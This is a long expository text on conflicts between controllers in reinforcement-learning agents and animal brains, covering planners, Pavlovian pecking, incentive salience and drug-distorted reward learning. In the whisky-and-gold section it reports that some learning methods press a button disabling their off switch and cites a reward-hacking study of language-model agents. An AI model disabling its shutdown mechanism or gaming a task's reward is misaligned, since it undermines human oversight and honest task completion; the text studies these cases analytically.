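Both networks receive a signal indicating which of two destinations is the current goal. The simple network learns to ignore it. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the full network, the agent always went to the destination that had been the goal more often, regardless of the signal.

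The simple network is not directly rewarded for reaching that destination, because the full network makes the final choice of action. Reward affects the simple network only through the behaviour it learns to imitate. In this respect it resembles the repeater that strengthens whatever the agent does. If the other destination had been more common in training, the simple network would presumably have favoured that one. Ignoring the signal causes errors, but under the formula the gain in simplicity outweighs them.

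Curiosity can give two controllers different rewards. In *Curious Meta-Controller*, Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2019) switch a simulated robot between a planner and a learner, depending on whether the planner's model is improving. The planner maximises only the predicted task reward, while the learner also gets a bonus for experience that is likely to improve the model.

Suppose one movement earns a task reward of 1 and another earns 0.5 plus a curiosity bonus of 0.8. The planner counts only the task reward and recommends the first, while the learner also counts the bonus and recommends the second. Both have added up their own rewards correctly, so this is a conflict of interest. It is temporary because the bonus shrinks as the model has less left to learn. Tran and Yu's program also gives its network a bonus for exploring, and leaves that bonus out of the reward predictions used to accept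 or reject plans. The bonus starts to shrink after the first success.

A conflict can last longer when people change the planner's instructions after training. *ProxPI* (2026) studies robots in which a trained policy suggests actions and a planner scores them by the requirements of a particular job. An arm might have learned to reach an object as fast as possible, while the planner must also keep it away from a person. If the training reward did not account for the person, a policy that estimated that reward perfectly would still favour the shortest path. More practice under the old reward would not help, but retraining with the new requirement might.

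A shared reward in the code therefore does not establish that two controllers have the same objective. That also depends on the rest of each controller's training formula, including any penalties or bonuses and whether these would remain once both controllers were fully informed.

### Consistent errors without a rival goal

For large language models, the training formula says much less about what the finished system will pursue, so researchers look for clues in its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how far these mistakes resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They usually give a model the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

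error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues evaluated models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same task with similar success rates. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the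 pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

They interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. The fork in the path shows why this interpretation is too strong. If the far branch counts as 1, the near branch counts as 0, and the far branch is correct, the measure gives the following results for four agents.

| Agent | Chooses far | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
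| Learner with an outdated value for the far branch | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed learner with a shorter horizon | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner that slips one time in five | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Planner and short-horizon learner in charge equally often, at random | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first two agents get identical scores, although one is mistaken and the other has a different objective. The last agent contains a real conflict of interest, yet half of its error is variance because control keeps switching between controllers. The consistency of an agent's error is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a rival goal.

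Hägele and colleagues' sampling method makes outdated estimates especially likely to count as bias. In the classical version of the measure, researchers retrain a model many times, so a misjudgement that arose by chance in one training run shows up as variance. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and vary only the examples in the prompt and the randomness in its answers, so a false belief stored in the network affects every sample in the same way.

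They divide bias further into the gap between the training objective and what the designers intended, and the gap between the training objective and the model's average behaviour. An outdated value belongs to the second part, but so would a rival goal the model had picked up in training.

Hägele and colleagues also note that bias exists only relative to a target. The short-horizon learner has a bias of 1 when measured against the planner's target and 0 against its own. Researchers who use the measure to look for a rival goal must first decide whose objective defines a correct answer.

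It would be better to separate the two cases by changing an agent's experience without changing its reward. For example, guided walks to the orchard would remove the outdated learner's bias but not the short-horizon learner's. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they kept the robot's task reward and changed which actions its network policy favoured. Most of the overestimation went away, as expected if missing experience was the cause.

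## An agent that expects to choose badly later

More experience can correct an outdated value, but an agent may also expect to make mistakes later that it won't be able to prevent. Such an agent might want fewer options even if its reward and horizon stay the same. A small test world from 2017 shows how this can happen.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment called "whisky and gold", in which an agent moves one cell at a time around a grid. Reaching the gold earns 50 and ends the episode, each step costs 1, and a flask of whisky on the direct route earns 5. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its actions that it picks at random, to 0.9. Because a random action matches the intended one a quarter of the time, the agent then makes its intended move 32.5 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9/4).

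In the layout described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the detour around the flask takes six steps and the direct route takes four. A sober agent can earn 50 − 6 = 44. An agent that drank and still walked straight to the gold would earn 5 + 50 − 4 = 51. An agent that drinks and takes N steps in total earns 55 − N, so it earns more than the sober agent only if it reaches the gold in fewer than 11 steps on average. That is unlikely, because in open space a drunk agent gets only about one cell closer to the gold every ten steps.

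Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a program that learns values with a neural network. The version using Q-learning drank the whisky, while the one using Sarsa, a related method, learned to walk around it. They left their other program, A2C, out of this test because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

### Assuming the best action or learning from the actual one

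The two methods differ only in which next action they count when they correct a cached value:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, the action actually taken next)

Q-learning estimates the value of drinking the whisky as if the agent will then walk straight to the gold, however often it has staggered before. Sarsa includes the staggering, so its estimate falls. Leike and colleagues write that methods like Q-learning "learn what is the best policy if it could be followed". They also found that Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky when each update used the actual rewards from three steps instead of one, and they turned this feature off so that it would not distort the comparison.

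They explained the result by a standard distinction between on-policy methods, which evaluate the behaviour the agent is following, and off-policy methods, which can evaluate some other behaviour. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not determine the result. When something alters the agent's actions, an on-policy method can count either the next action the agent's policy proposes or the one the agent takes. They tested both versions of Sarsa in a smaller grid, where the drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold. The version that counted proposed actions drank the whisky, as Q-learning did. The version that counted actual actions avoided it, as did a method that compared whole policies by the total reward they earned.

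The outcome also depends on what the programmer treats as an action. If the program recorded the agent's intended move and treated the stagger as part of the environment's response, Q-learning, too, would learn to avoid the whisky.

Designers do not always want an agent to allow for how it will actually behave later. In another test world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the methods that avoided the whisky also pressed the button, while those that drank it did not. A method that learns from what actually happens treats an interruption as just another reason the agent might not reach the goal.

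Language models have more recently faced the same problem as the 2017 programs. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a map that described the whisky only as an item worth 5. With fixed instructions, both models typically took the item and scored about 1, which is 5 minus the penalty for four steps. When the models could review three episodes and rewrite their own instructions, they learned to take the detour from the rewards alone. In a version that also gave warnings of danger, the new instructions were to treat the whisky's cell as "equivalent to a wall", which in effect removed the option of taking it.

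Çağatan and Zhao (2026) say in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that the four models they tested nearly solved the task, but the scores are weak evidence that the models foresaw the danger. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, although a sober agent can earn at most 44. To average that much, it would have to drink in more than half of its episodes and then walk almost straight to the gold, so the whisky probably did not randomise its moves in that version of the task.

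The definition of Q used so far assumes the best action at every later step, and under it drinking is worth 51. The Q-learner's value is wrong only as a forecast of what this particular agent will earn. Without the staggering, both methods would favor drinking the whisky, so there is no conflict of interest under the full-information test. As long as the staggering remains, a lid on the flask could help even an agent whose policy is to avoid the whisky. Even while sober, Rainbow chose a fifth of its actions at random, so it could have stepped onto the flask by accident.

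### When an extra option lowers the value of a menu

Suppose option a always gives a reward of 10, while option b gives 4 nine times in ten and 15 the rest of the time. The later chooser sees b's reward before choosing. An accurate chooser takes b when it gives 15 and a otherwise, for an average reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5. Committing to a gives 10, so keeping both options adds 0.5 on average.

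Now suppose that the chooser picks the wrong option with probability e. Wrong choices earn 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 on average, so the menu with both options is worth

(1 − e) × 10.5 + e × 4.6 = 10.5 − 5.9e

This falls below 10 once e exceeds 0.5 / 5.9, or about 0.085. An agent that expects to choose wrongly more than about one time in twelve does better by giving up option b.

The reward and the horizon are the same before and after the commitment. At e = 0.2 the menu is worth 9.32, so the agent that makes the commitment and the later chooser each gain 0.68 from removing b. At the fork in the path, by contrast, the planner gained 5 from the fence and the short-horizon learner lost 1. If the chooser became accurate (e = 0), removing b would instead cause a loss of 0.5.

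Taking b on an ordinary day matters much more than missing it on a lucky day, because it loses 6 rather than 5 and nine days in ten are ordinary. If the chooser's only mistake were taking b on ordinary days, commitment would be better once this happened on more than about 9 per cent of them. Commitment would never be better than a chooser that only missed lucky days, because that chooser would still earn 10 if it missed all of them.

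Merely lacking information does no harm here either. A chooser that knows the odds but can't see today's reward for b will value b at 5.1 and take a every time. A chooser can always ignore what it knows and take a, so adding b cannot lower its average reward if it has correct odds and makes the best use of its information.

### Mistakes that look like temptation

Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, studies people who expect their own mistakes and choose menus accordingly. Someone who orders different dishes on different days may have changing tastes or may be making mistakes, and the orders alone may not show which. Menu choices can help to separate the two. If tastes change, a longer menu can only help, as it did for the cocoa drinker. If the diner makes mistakes, the menu is worth

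Σ (probability of choosing each option × its true value)

and an extra option can lower this sum.

In Ke's model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to a measure that rises with the option's true value. One example is the value raised to a power k, where a higher k means fewer mistakes. With k = 2, the chooser in the example above would take b on about 14 per cent of ordinary days, and the menu would be worth 9.6. With k = 3, it would take b on 6 per cent of them, and the menu would be worth slightly more than 10.

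Improving a bad option can make a menu worse. Suppose k is 2 and a menu has options worth 10 and 1. The chooser picks the worse option about 1 per cent of the time, so the menu is worth 9.91. If the worse option improves from 1 to 4, the chooser picks it 14 per cent of the time, and the menu's value falls to 9.17. The value falls because the chooser more easily mistakes the improved option for the best one.

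This could look like temptation to an economist who saw only the menu choices. The menu offering 10 or 4 is worth less than the 10 alone and more than the 4 alone. In Ke's model, the same holds for any two menus with no option in common, because the value of the combined menu is a weighted average of their values. Set betweenness, the axiom behind Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, requires the combined menu's value to lie between those of the two separate menus. The self-control group in Toussaert's experiment could therefore have expected occasional slips, though their later choices count against this explanation.

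An agent that expects to make mistakes may still decide badly about whether to commit. Ke assumes that people are as prone to error when choosing between menus as when choosing from them. With k = 2, the agent in the example would therefore choose the commitment worth 10 over the menu worth 9.6 only 52 per cent of the time.

An agent may also misjudge its own error rate. If e is really 0.2 but the agent believes it is 0.05, it will keep both options, expecting to earn 10.2, but will earn only 9.32. In *Anticipating preference reversals*, Le Yaouanq (2015) proposes detecting such misjudgements by comparing people's commitments with their later choices. People who commit more than their later choices seem to justify may be too pessimistic, but Le Yaouanq also identifies conditions under which they may just want to avoid the burden of deciding.

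### Controllers as a team

An earlier controller that shares a later one's objective might want fewer options for a second reason, which is that it knows something the later one does not. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such groups, which they called teams. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The planner and the model-free controller in the model of Daw and colleagues nearly fit this definition because they estimate the same reward from different information.

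Members of a team all receive the same payoff, so they have no reason to mislead each other when they follow the plan for sending messages and acting that gives the highest joint payoff. If one member could gain by sending a false message, the others would gain too, and the plan would not have been the best one. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe this as an automatic incentive to cooperate, though the limits and costs of communication still apply.

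Those limits can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose that option a still yields 10, but b now yields 15 on 60% of days and 4 on the rest. The later controller has only these odds, so it values b at 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6 and always takes it. The earlier controller observes each morning what b will yield. If it could pass this on, the agent would take a on the bad days and average 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13. Without a message, the agent averages 2.4 less, even though both controllers act optimally given their information.

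If the earlier controller cannot send a message but can remove options, it should remove b on the bad days. The agent then earns 13 again. Removing b has the same effect as a message here, and the later chooser has no reason to resist, since it would avoid b itself if it had the information. If each removal reduced the reward by 7, however, the earlier controller would do better to leave b in place and lose 6.

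Time can limit communication too. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) consider a team that has to divide up resources before its members have finished exchanging messages. A planner that has to act before finishing its search similarly decides without some of the relevant information.

The argument about honesty has two limits. It shows that no member would gain by departing from the best joint plan, but not that two controllers would find it. They could settle into a worse arrangement in which one sends no useful messages because the other ignores them, and the other ignores them because they are useless. The argument also requires the whole payoff to be shared. In Blanes i Vidal and Möller's *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, the members have a common goal but each must put in effort. A member who learns that the favoured project is worse than an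 alternative may keep quiet for fear of discouraging the others, so the team may choose the favoured project even though every member privately knows that the alternative is better. Two controllers that share a reward but are each penalised for their own effort could have the same problem.

### Private information and different horizons

Unequal information has different effects when the objectives also differ. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models a brain in which a forward-looking system lacks some information held by a system that cares mainly about the present. Brocas and Carrillo show that the forward-looking system does best to impose a rule linking consumption to work in every period, which they summarise in the working-paper version as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

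A simpler example shows why such a rule can help. Suppose that half of all days are special. A treat gives 6 units of enjoyment on a special day and 2 on an ordinary one, and always does 4 units of harm later. The far-sighted system counts the later harm, so it favors the treat only on special days, when the net gain is 2. The short-sighted system ignores the later harm and favors the treat every day. Only the short-sighted system can detect whether a day is special.

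The far-sighted system could ask the short-sighted one whether the day is special, but the short-sighted one would gain by always saying yes. Suppose instead that extra work takes effort worth 3 today and brings in 3 later. The far-sighted system is indifferent to this work, while the short-sighted one counts only the effort. If each treat requires extra work, the short-sighted system will accept both on special days, for a net 3, and refuse both on ordinary days, when it would lose 1.

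| Arrangement | Days with a treat | Far-sighted system's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | all | 0 |
| Complete ban | none | 0 |
| Extra work for every treat | special days only | 1 |

The rule gets the far-sighted system the result it would have chosen if it had known what kind of day it was. It works because the short-sighted system's choice reveals the kind of day, which that system would not report truthfully.

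If the far-sighted system learned what kind of day it was, it could drop the work requirement and ban the treat on ordinary days. The short-sighted system would still want the treat on those days, so the conflict of interest would remain. If the short-sighted system instead counted the later harm in full, it would refuse the treat on ordinary days by itself and have no reason to misreport the day. In this example, a restriction is needed because the two systems have different horizons, and it takes the form of a bargain because only the short-sighted system knows what kind of day it is.

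The best rule depends on how the objectives differ. Brocas and Carrillo find that a cap on consumption is best when private information combines with incentive salience, an exaggerated pull towards certain rewards. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) later models a coordinator that divides limited resources among brain systems, each of which knows how much its own task requires. A system that cared only about its own task would have a reason to exaggerate its needs, unlike one that shared the team's objective.

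Unequal information alone can therefore make a restriction worthwhile between controllers with the same objective, but only until the later chooser has the missing facts and uses them correctly. Embrey suggests a way to distinguish estimation errors from conflicts of interest in people. An error caused by poor communication between systems should appear whatever a person's emotional state, unless the person knows about the error and corrects for it. A dieter who needs the rule about burgers only when hungry does not fit that pattern well, though hunger might also make the dieter's estimates less accurate.

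## A pigeon that pecks and so loses its food

An agent can fail to act on correctly learned values for reasons other than random slips. A hungry animal tends to approach and handle anything that signals food, and may do so even when this makes it lose the food. Psychologists call this Pavlovian control, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs salivated at signals that came before food. The animal learns what the signal predicts, but its response to that prediction is largely inborn. The planner and the model-free learner are instrumental controllers, meaning they choose actions for their consequences.

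### Pecks that never earn food

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins repeatedly lit a pigeon's pecking key and then delivered grain whatever the pigeon did, so pecking neither gained nor lost it any food. Of their 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the lit key within 160 trials, and most first did so between trials 20 and 40, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026).

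A year later, Williams and Williams changed the procedure so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. A pigeon could therefore eat every time by leaving the key alone. This procedure became known as negative automaintenance. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that most of the pigeons pecked less than they would have for free food but never stopped, and that only one, labelled P19, collected more than 90 per cent of the grain. They also built a simulation to match the persistent birds, in which the simulated pigeons lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session.

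The real pigeons could redirect their pecks. Williams and Williams added a second key that lit up at the same time but had no effect on the food, and the pigeons came to prefer it. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning, the pigeons quickly switched keys. They pecked a third key, which was always lit, when it was the only one available, but rarely when either of the others was lit.

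Sanabria and colleagues reported less persistent pecking in 2006. Their pigeons largely stopped, and the remaining pecks were no more than expected if the light had ceased to signal food. Their procedure differed slightly in that the light stayed on for a fixed time even after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the birds may have differed too. Some rats approach a signal for food while others go to where the food will arrive, and pigeons may vary in the same way. The idea is plausible, but both groups of pigeons were small, and Lesaint and colleagues tuned their model by hand to fit each group. They also describe an experiment with four squirrel monkeys, only one of which kept making the response that lost it food, and only in the early sessions.

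### A correct forecast and the wrong response

Dayan and colleagues reproduce the persistent pecking with a simple model. Their simulated pigeon learns the value of withholding a peck, q(N), the value of pecking, q(G), and the average reward when the light comes on, v. Food counts as 1 and no food as 0. The model then adds an inborn push towards pecking, which grows with the amount of food the pigeon expects:

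pull towards withholding = (1 − ω) × [q(N) − v]

pull towards pecking = (1 − ω) × [q(G) − v] + ω × v

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the inborn response relative to what the pigeon has learned about its actions. The terms in square brackets are called advantages, and they measure how much better or worse an action is than the average. The probability of withholding depends on the difference between the two pulls:

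P(withhold) = σ(μ × [(1 − ω) × (q(N) − q(G)) − ωv])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is 0. A higher μ makes the pigeon follow the stronger pull more reliably.

With enough experience of both actions, q(N) reaches 1 and q(G) reaches 0. The pigeon eats only when it withholds, so if its behaviour settles down, v equals the probability of withholding. Putting these values into the formula gives

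v = σ(μ(1 − ω − ωv))

When ω is above 0, the right-hand side falls as v rises, so the equation has only one solution. If ω is 2/3 and v is 1/2, the expression in brackets is 1 − 2/3 − 1/3 = 0, and σ(0) is 1/2. A pigeon with this weight therefore withholds on half the trials, whatever μ is. Solving the equation for other weights gives these results.

| Weight on the inborn response (ω) | Withholds, μ = 5 | Withholds, μ = 20 |
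|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% |

Following the stronger pull more reliably helps the pigeon when ω is below 2/3 and hurts it when ω is above.

Even with ω at 1, the pigeon does not peck on every trial. Each peck cancels the food, which lowers v and weakens the next urge to peck. When the pigeon doesn't peck, food follows the light and v rises again. Losing food can therefore reduce pecking but never end it, because a pigeon that stopped pecking would get food on every trial, which would bring the urge to its strongest.

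When ω is 0.8, this pigeon has learned that withholding brings food and pecking does not, and its forecast of 0.38 equals what it earns on average. It has no wrong estimate to correct, unlike the rat, which had an outdated cached value and kept pressing for unwanted food.

### The same goal with fewer actions

Dayan and colleagues argue that the Pavlovian system can produce this behaviour while pursuing the same goals with a "rigid and impoverished set of actions", mostly approach and withdrawal. Approaching a signal for food usually helps an animal to eat, so evolution may have favoured a high ω. The system can look short-sighted because it directs its responses at things within reach. In their example, a cream bun in a bakery window distracts someone on the way to work.

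Other animals show how rigid these responses can be. Dayan and colleagues describe chicks that could reach food only by running away from it, and never learned to do so, and dogs that saw food on the other side of a curved fence. Dogs released far from the fence ran around it, but those released close by ran straight towards the food and failed to reach it. If the approach served a separate interest in getting close to food, the dogs near the fence should have taken the detour too, because it would have brought them closer.

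The maze that Dayan and colleagues simulate is less convincing support for shared goals. An agent heads for food in a grid of 8 by 12 squares while a light that it associates with food shines elsewhere. The agent reaches the food when ω is low and goes to the light from almost anywhere when ω is high. At intermediate values, the result depends on where it starts. But the simulated Pavlovian system follows the best route to the light, including detours around a fence, so in effect its objective is to reach the light. Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it rather like an instrumental controller. They also note that animals will work to switch on a light that has signalled food, which shows that instrumental controllers value the light too but doesn't give the agent a reason to walk to it.

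In the pigeon's case, the estimates are already correct, so more information changes nothing in the full-information test. But the test also requires both controllers to be free of error, and a controller that chose by true values, with food as its goal, would not peck. If food is the goal of both controllers, they have no conflict of interest. Covering the key would raise the pigeon's average reward from 0.38 to 1, a gain of 0.62 for both controllers by their shared measure.

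The disagreement is better described as a constraint on the pigeon's choice of action than as an ordinary estimation disagreement, because knowing the true values does not end it. The Pavlovian system can be wrong about whether food is coming, but it cannot use the fact that pecking cancels the food. Pecking is still a mistake when judged by the pigeon's own reward.

Lesaint and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their model. They point out that two standard reinforcement-learning controllers would eventually agree on the best policy here, and so could not explain the lasting difference between birds. They therefore combine a planner with a system that attaches values to objects, such as the light, instead of to actions in a situation. This also explains why the pigeons preferred the harmless key. Food follows that key even after a peck, so it keeps a higher value than the key that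 cancels food when pecked. The earlier model would need extra assumptions to explain this preference, because it treats a single action as inborn.

The pecking alone doesn't show that the Pavlovian system's objective is to touch things that signal food, just as a sneeze doesn't show that part of a person has an interest in sneezing. If the system did have that objective, this would be a conflict of interest.

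### People who press when they should wait

People show a milder version of the same bias. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults had to learn by trial and error how to respond to each of four abstract pictures. The correct response was to press a button for two of the pictures and to hold back for the other two. In each pair, one picture gave them a chance to win a pound and the other a chance to avoid losing one. The correct response brought the better outcome 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong response 20 per cent. People learned much more successfully to press for a reward and hold back to avoid a loss than to hold back for a reward and press to avoid a loss.

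Guitart-Masip and colleagues describe this bias with a formula much like the pigeon's:

weight of pressing = Q(press) + b + πV

weight of holding back = Q(hold back)

Here b is a general tendency to press, V is the average outcome after seeing the picture, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian influence. When a person has to hold back to win, the true values are 0.8 for holding back and 0.2 for pressing. If the person has learned both values and expects 0.7 on average, then with π at 1 and b at 0, pressing has a weight of 0.9, which exceeds the 0.8 for holding back. When the possible outcome is a loss, V is negative and discourages pressing.

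Later experiments found the same pattern. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance* (2024), people chose correctly 81.1 per cent of the time when they had to press to win, but only 65.1 per cent when they had to hold back to win. *Early reduction in aversive Pavlovian bias as a mediator of anhedonia improvement* (2026) also found low accuracy when people had to hold back to win, and its best-fitting model included separate Pavlovian biases for rewards and losses.

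The balance between the two systems may depend on an estimate. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) proposes that the brain favours whichever system predicts reward better. If a person's actions make little difference to the outcome, learning a separate value for each action has little benefit, so the Pavlovian system should gain influence. The study found that people were indeed more biased towards approach when they had less control. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh, 2021) reports that a brain rhythm in the frontal cortex tracked how much control people appeared to infer, and that these inferences predicted the Pavlovian influence on their choices.

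If pigeons did the same, losing food by pecking should teach them that their actions matter, and ω should fall. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise withholding from 38 to 95 per cent. The original disagreement would then come partly from an estimation error about which controller to trust, not about what pecking does. This explanation fits the pigeons that stopped pecking better than those that continued.

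It is also unclear how far practice helps people. *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* (2021) reports no training effect among 42 people who practised a similar button-pressing task. A fixed constraint would explain this result, but people might instead need longer or different practice to change an estimate of control.

### A salt signal that rats suddenly wanted

Pavlovian responses may be rigid, but the values behind them can change very quickly. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes an experiment in which a lever appeared just before rats received a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats approached and nibbled a second lever, which signalled a squirt of sugar solution.

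Days later, the experimenters gave the rats drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deprivation, which these rats had never experienced. The first time the rats saw the salt lever in this state, before they had tasted any more salt, they approached and nibbled it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. Their response to the sugar lever did not change.

Researchers call the pull of such a signal incentive salience, or "wanting", to distinguish it from pleasure. An ordinary cached value could not have produced the change, because every previous squirt had been unpleasant. The rats must have learned that the lever signalled salt in particular, and their brains must have revalued salt according to the body's current state. Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian predictions can use a model of the world too. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues,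 2024) reports a similar shift in dopamine. After rats ate until they were full, a signal for food quickly triggered less dopamine, without any new pairing of the two.

In 2009, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues proposed a formula for such changes in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. One version is

"wanting" for a signal = κ × r + γ × V(next)

where r is the immediate reward learned earlier, V(next) is the value of what follows, and κ depends on the state of the body and brain. If a food has an r of 4 and nothing follows it, doubling κ from 1 to 2 raises "wanting" from 4 to 8. A positive κ cannot turn a dislike into an attraction, though, so the salt result needs a negative one or the model's other version, which uses a logarithm. Dayan and Berridge also object that the brain must know which reward is coming in order to apply the right κ, so the formula already requires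 part of a model. *Reward Bases* (2024) offers a simpler mechanism, which stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current state.

The salt experiment partly supports the view that the two systems share their goals. The lever became attractive when the body's signals made salt valuable. The response was still rigid, since the rats nibbled a metal lever that wasn't salty and had never given them salt for pressing it. Some researchers think that an animal has to taste a food in a new bodily state before its instrumental controller can revalue it. If so, the two systems could disagree about what salt is worth, but only until the animal tasted it.

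Shared goals are harder to defend when "wanting" rises without any change in the reward. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which stimulating the brain's dopamine or opioid systems made a signal more attractive. If this raises κ to 2, a food that still yields 4 will have a "wanting" of 8 and be chosen over an alternative worth 5. The 2009 model is meant to cover such "irrational wanting", including cases where the agent knows that the reward does not deserve it. Information does not remove this disagreement. It would be a conflict of interest if the Pavlovian system had an objective under which the food really was worth 8. If the 8 only drives the choice and corresponds to no reward, it is a distortion between value and action, as with the pigeon. Drug cues also raise the question of whether the extra "wanting" reflects a separate objective or a distortion.

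### Whether pecking needs its own reward

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) argues that conditioning governs expectation and that a signal cannot impose behaviour. In his view, the clink of ice in a glass leads a person to expect a drink, but some reward must still motivate the drinking. Theorists once thought that the sound could directly make someone drink. Ainslie points out that conditioned responses often differ from the responses they supposedly copy, and that motivated behaviour can override them. He also asks how "wanted" options could compete with others if "wanting" is separate from reward, since options that can replace one another must be comparable on a common scale.

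On this view, a pigeon that pecks away its food must be getting something else from pecking. The model of Dayan and colleagues shows why its choices alone could not rule this out. With ω at 0.8 and μ at 5, the inborn push has the same effect on choice as an extra reward of

ωv / (1 − ω) = 0.8 × 0.38 / 0.2 ≈ 1.5

for each peck. An observer could say that the pigeon values a peck at one and a half times the food it loses. But the model also answers Ainslie's question about competition. It puts the learned values and the inborn push on one scale by adding them, even though the pigeon never receives the extra 1.5. Influences can compete on a common scale without each of them being a reward.

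One possible reward for pecking is turning off the light. In one experiment, three of four pigeons stopped pecking when their pecks could no longer turn it off immediately, which suggests that turning it off had been rewarding them. But in another, pecks cancelled the food and left the light on, and pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials. Reward also affected how often pigeons made longer pecks, but not how often they made very brief ones. The brief pecks are difficult to explain if reward selects all behaviour.

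Letting a pigeon choose between two chambers could test Ainslie's view more directly. Both would have the same light and food, but one would have its key covered. A pigeon that valued each peck at 1.5 would average 0.38 from food and 0.93 from pecking in the open chamber, or about 1.3 in total, and should prefer it to the covered one, which gives 1. A pigeon that wanted only food and could predict its own pecking should choose the covered chamber. The pigeon would have to choose out of sight of the light, which might otherwise attract it to the open chamber regardless of what it valued.

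## A drug that distorts the reward signal

The pigeon pecked even though its value estimates were correct. A drug might instead corrupt the values and leave the link between value and action intact. Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine in the brain, and dopamine seems to carry the prediction errors that the model-free controller learns from. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish worked out what would happen if a drug chemically produced part of that signal, regardless of what the animal expected.

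### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a reward stops changing the cached value once the learner predicts it correctly, because the prediction error is then 0. Redish's drug user has a different prediction error:

δ = max { γᵈ × [R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D, D }

The agent leaves state S after a delay d and enters state S′, where it gets the drug. R(S′) is the real reward there, V(S) and V(S′) are cached values, and D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes. The first term in the braces is the usual prediction error plus the surge. Because the formula takes the larger of the two terms, the error can't fall below D, however high V(S) has become. (Redish says that the rule reduces to ordinary learning when D is 0. Read literally, it would then rule out all disappointments, so the floor has to apply only when a drug is present.)

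The floor matters more than the surge. If the drug only added D to the usual error, the cached value would stop rising once it exceeded the real reward by D, as it would with an ordinary bonus.

Suppose a food and a drug each give an immediate real reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and D is 0.1. All cached values start at 0.

| Uses | Food | Food with an ordinary bonus of 0.1 | Drug with D = 0.1 |
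|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 5.77 |

The drug and the bonus have the same effect for the first 23 uses. After that, the bonus levels off at an excess of 0.1, while each further use of the drug adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to its cached value, without limit. At the 123rd use the drug's cached value passes 2, so the learner values it above a food with twice the real reward.

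The growth depends on continued use. An agent that always took the option with the higher cached value would stay with the better food and never reach the 123rd use. Redish's simulated agents favoured the more valuable option but did not always choose it, so they kept sampling the drug. How often they chose the drug depended on the size of the alternative reward and on how much experience they had.

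Redish also put a price on both the drug and natural rewards. As the price rose, his agents cut back on natural rewards about twice as steeply as on the drug. Because the drug's cached value keeps growing while the price stays fixed, heavy users should respond to price less than new users do. By contrast, the theory of "rational addiction" by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assumes that users maximise their utility over time. Redish takes that theory to predict that demand for drugs is about as sensitive to price as demand for other goods. His own model also implies that paying people to abstain should work best early in their drug use.

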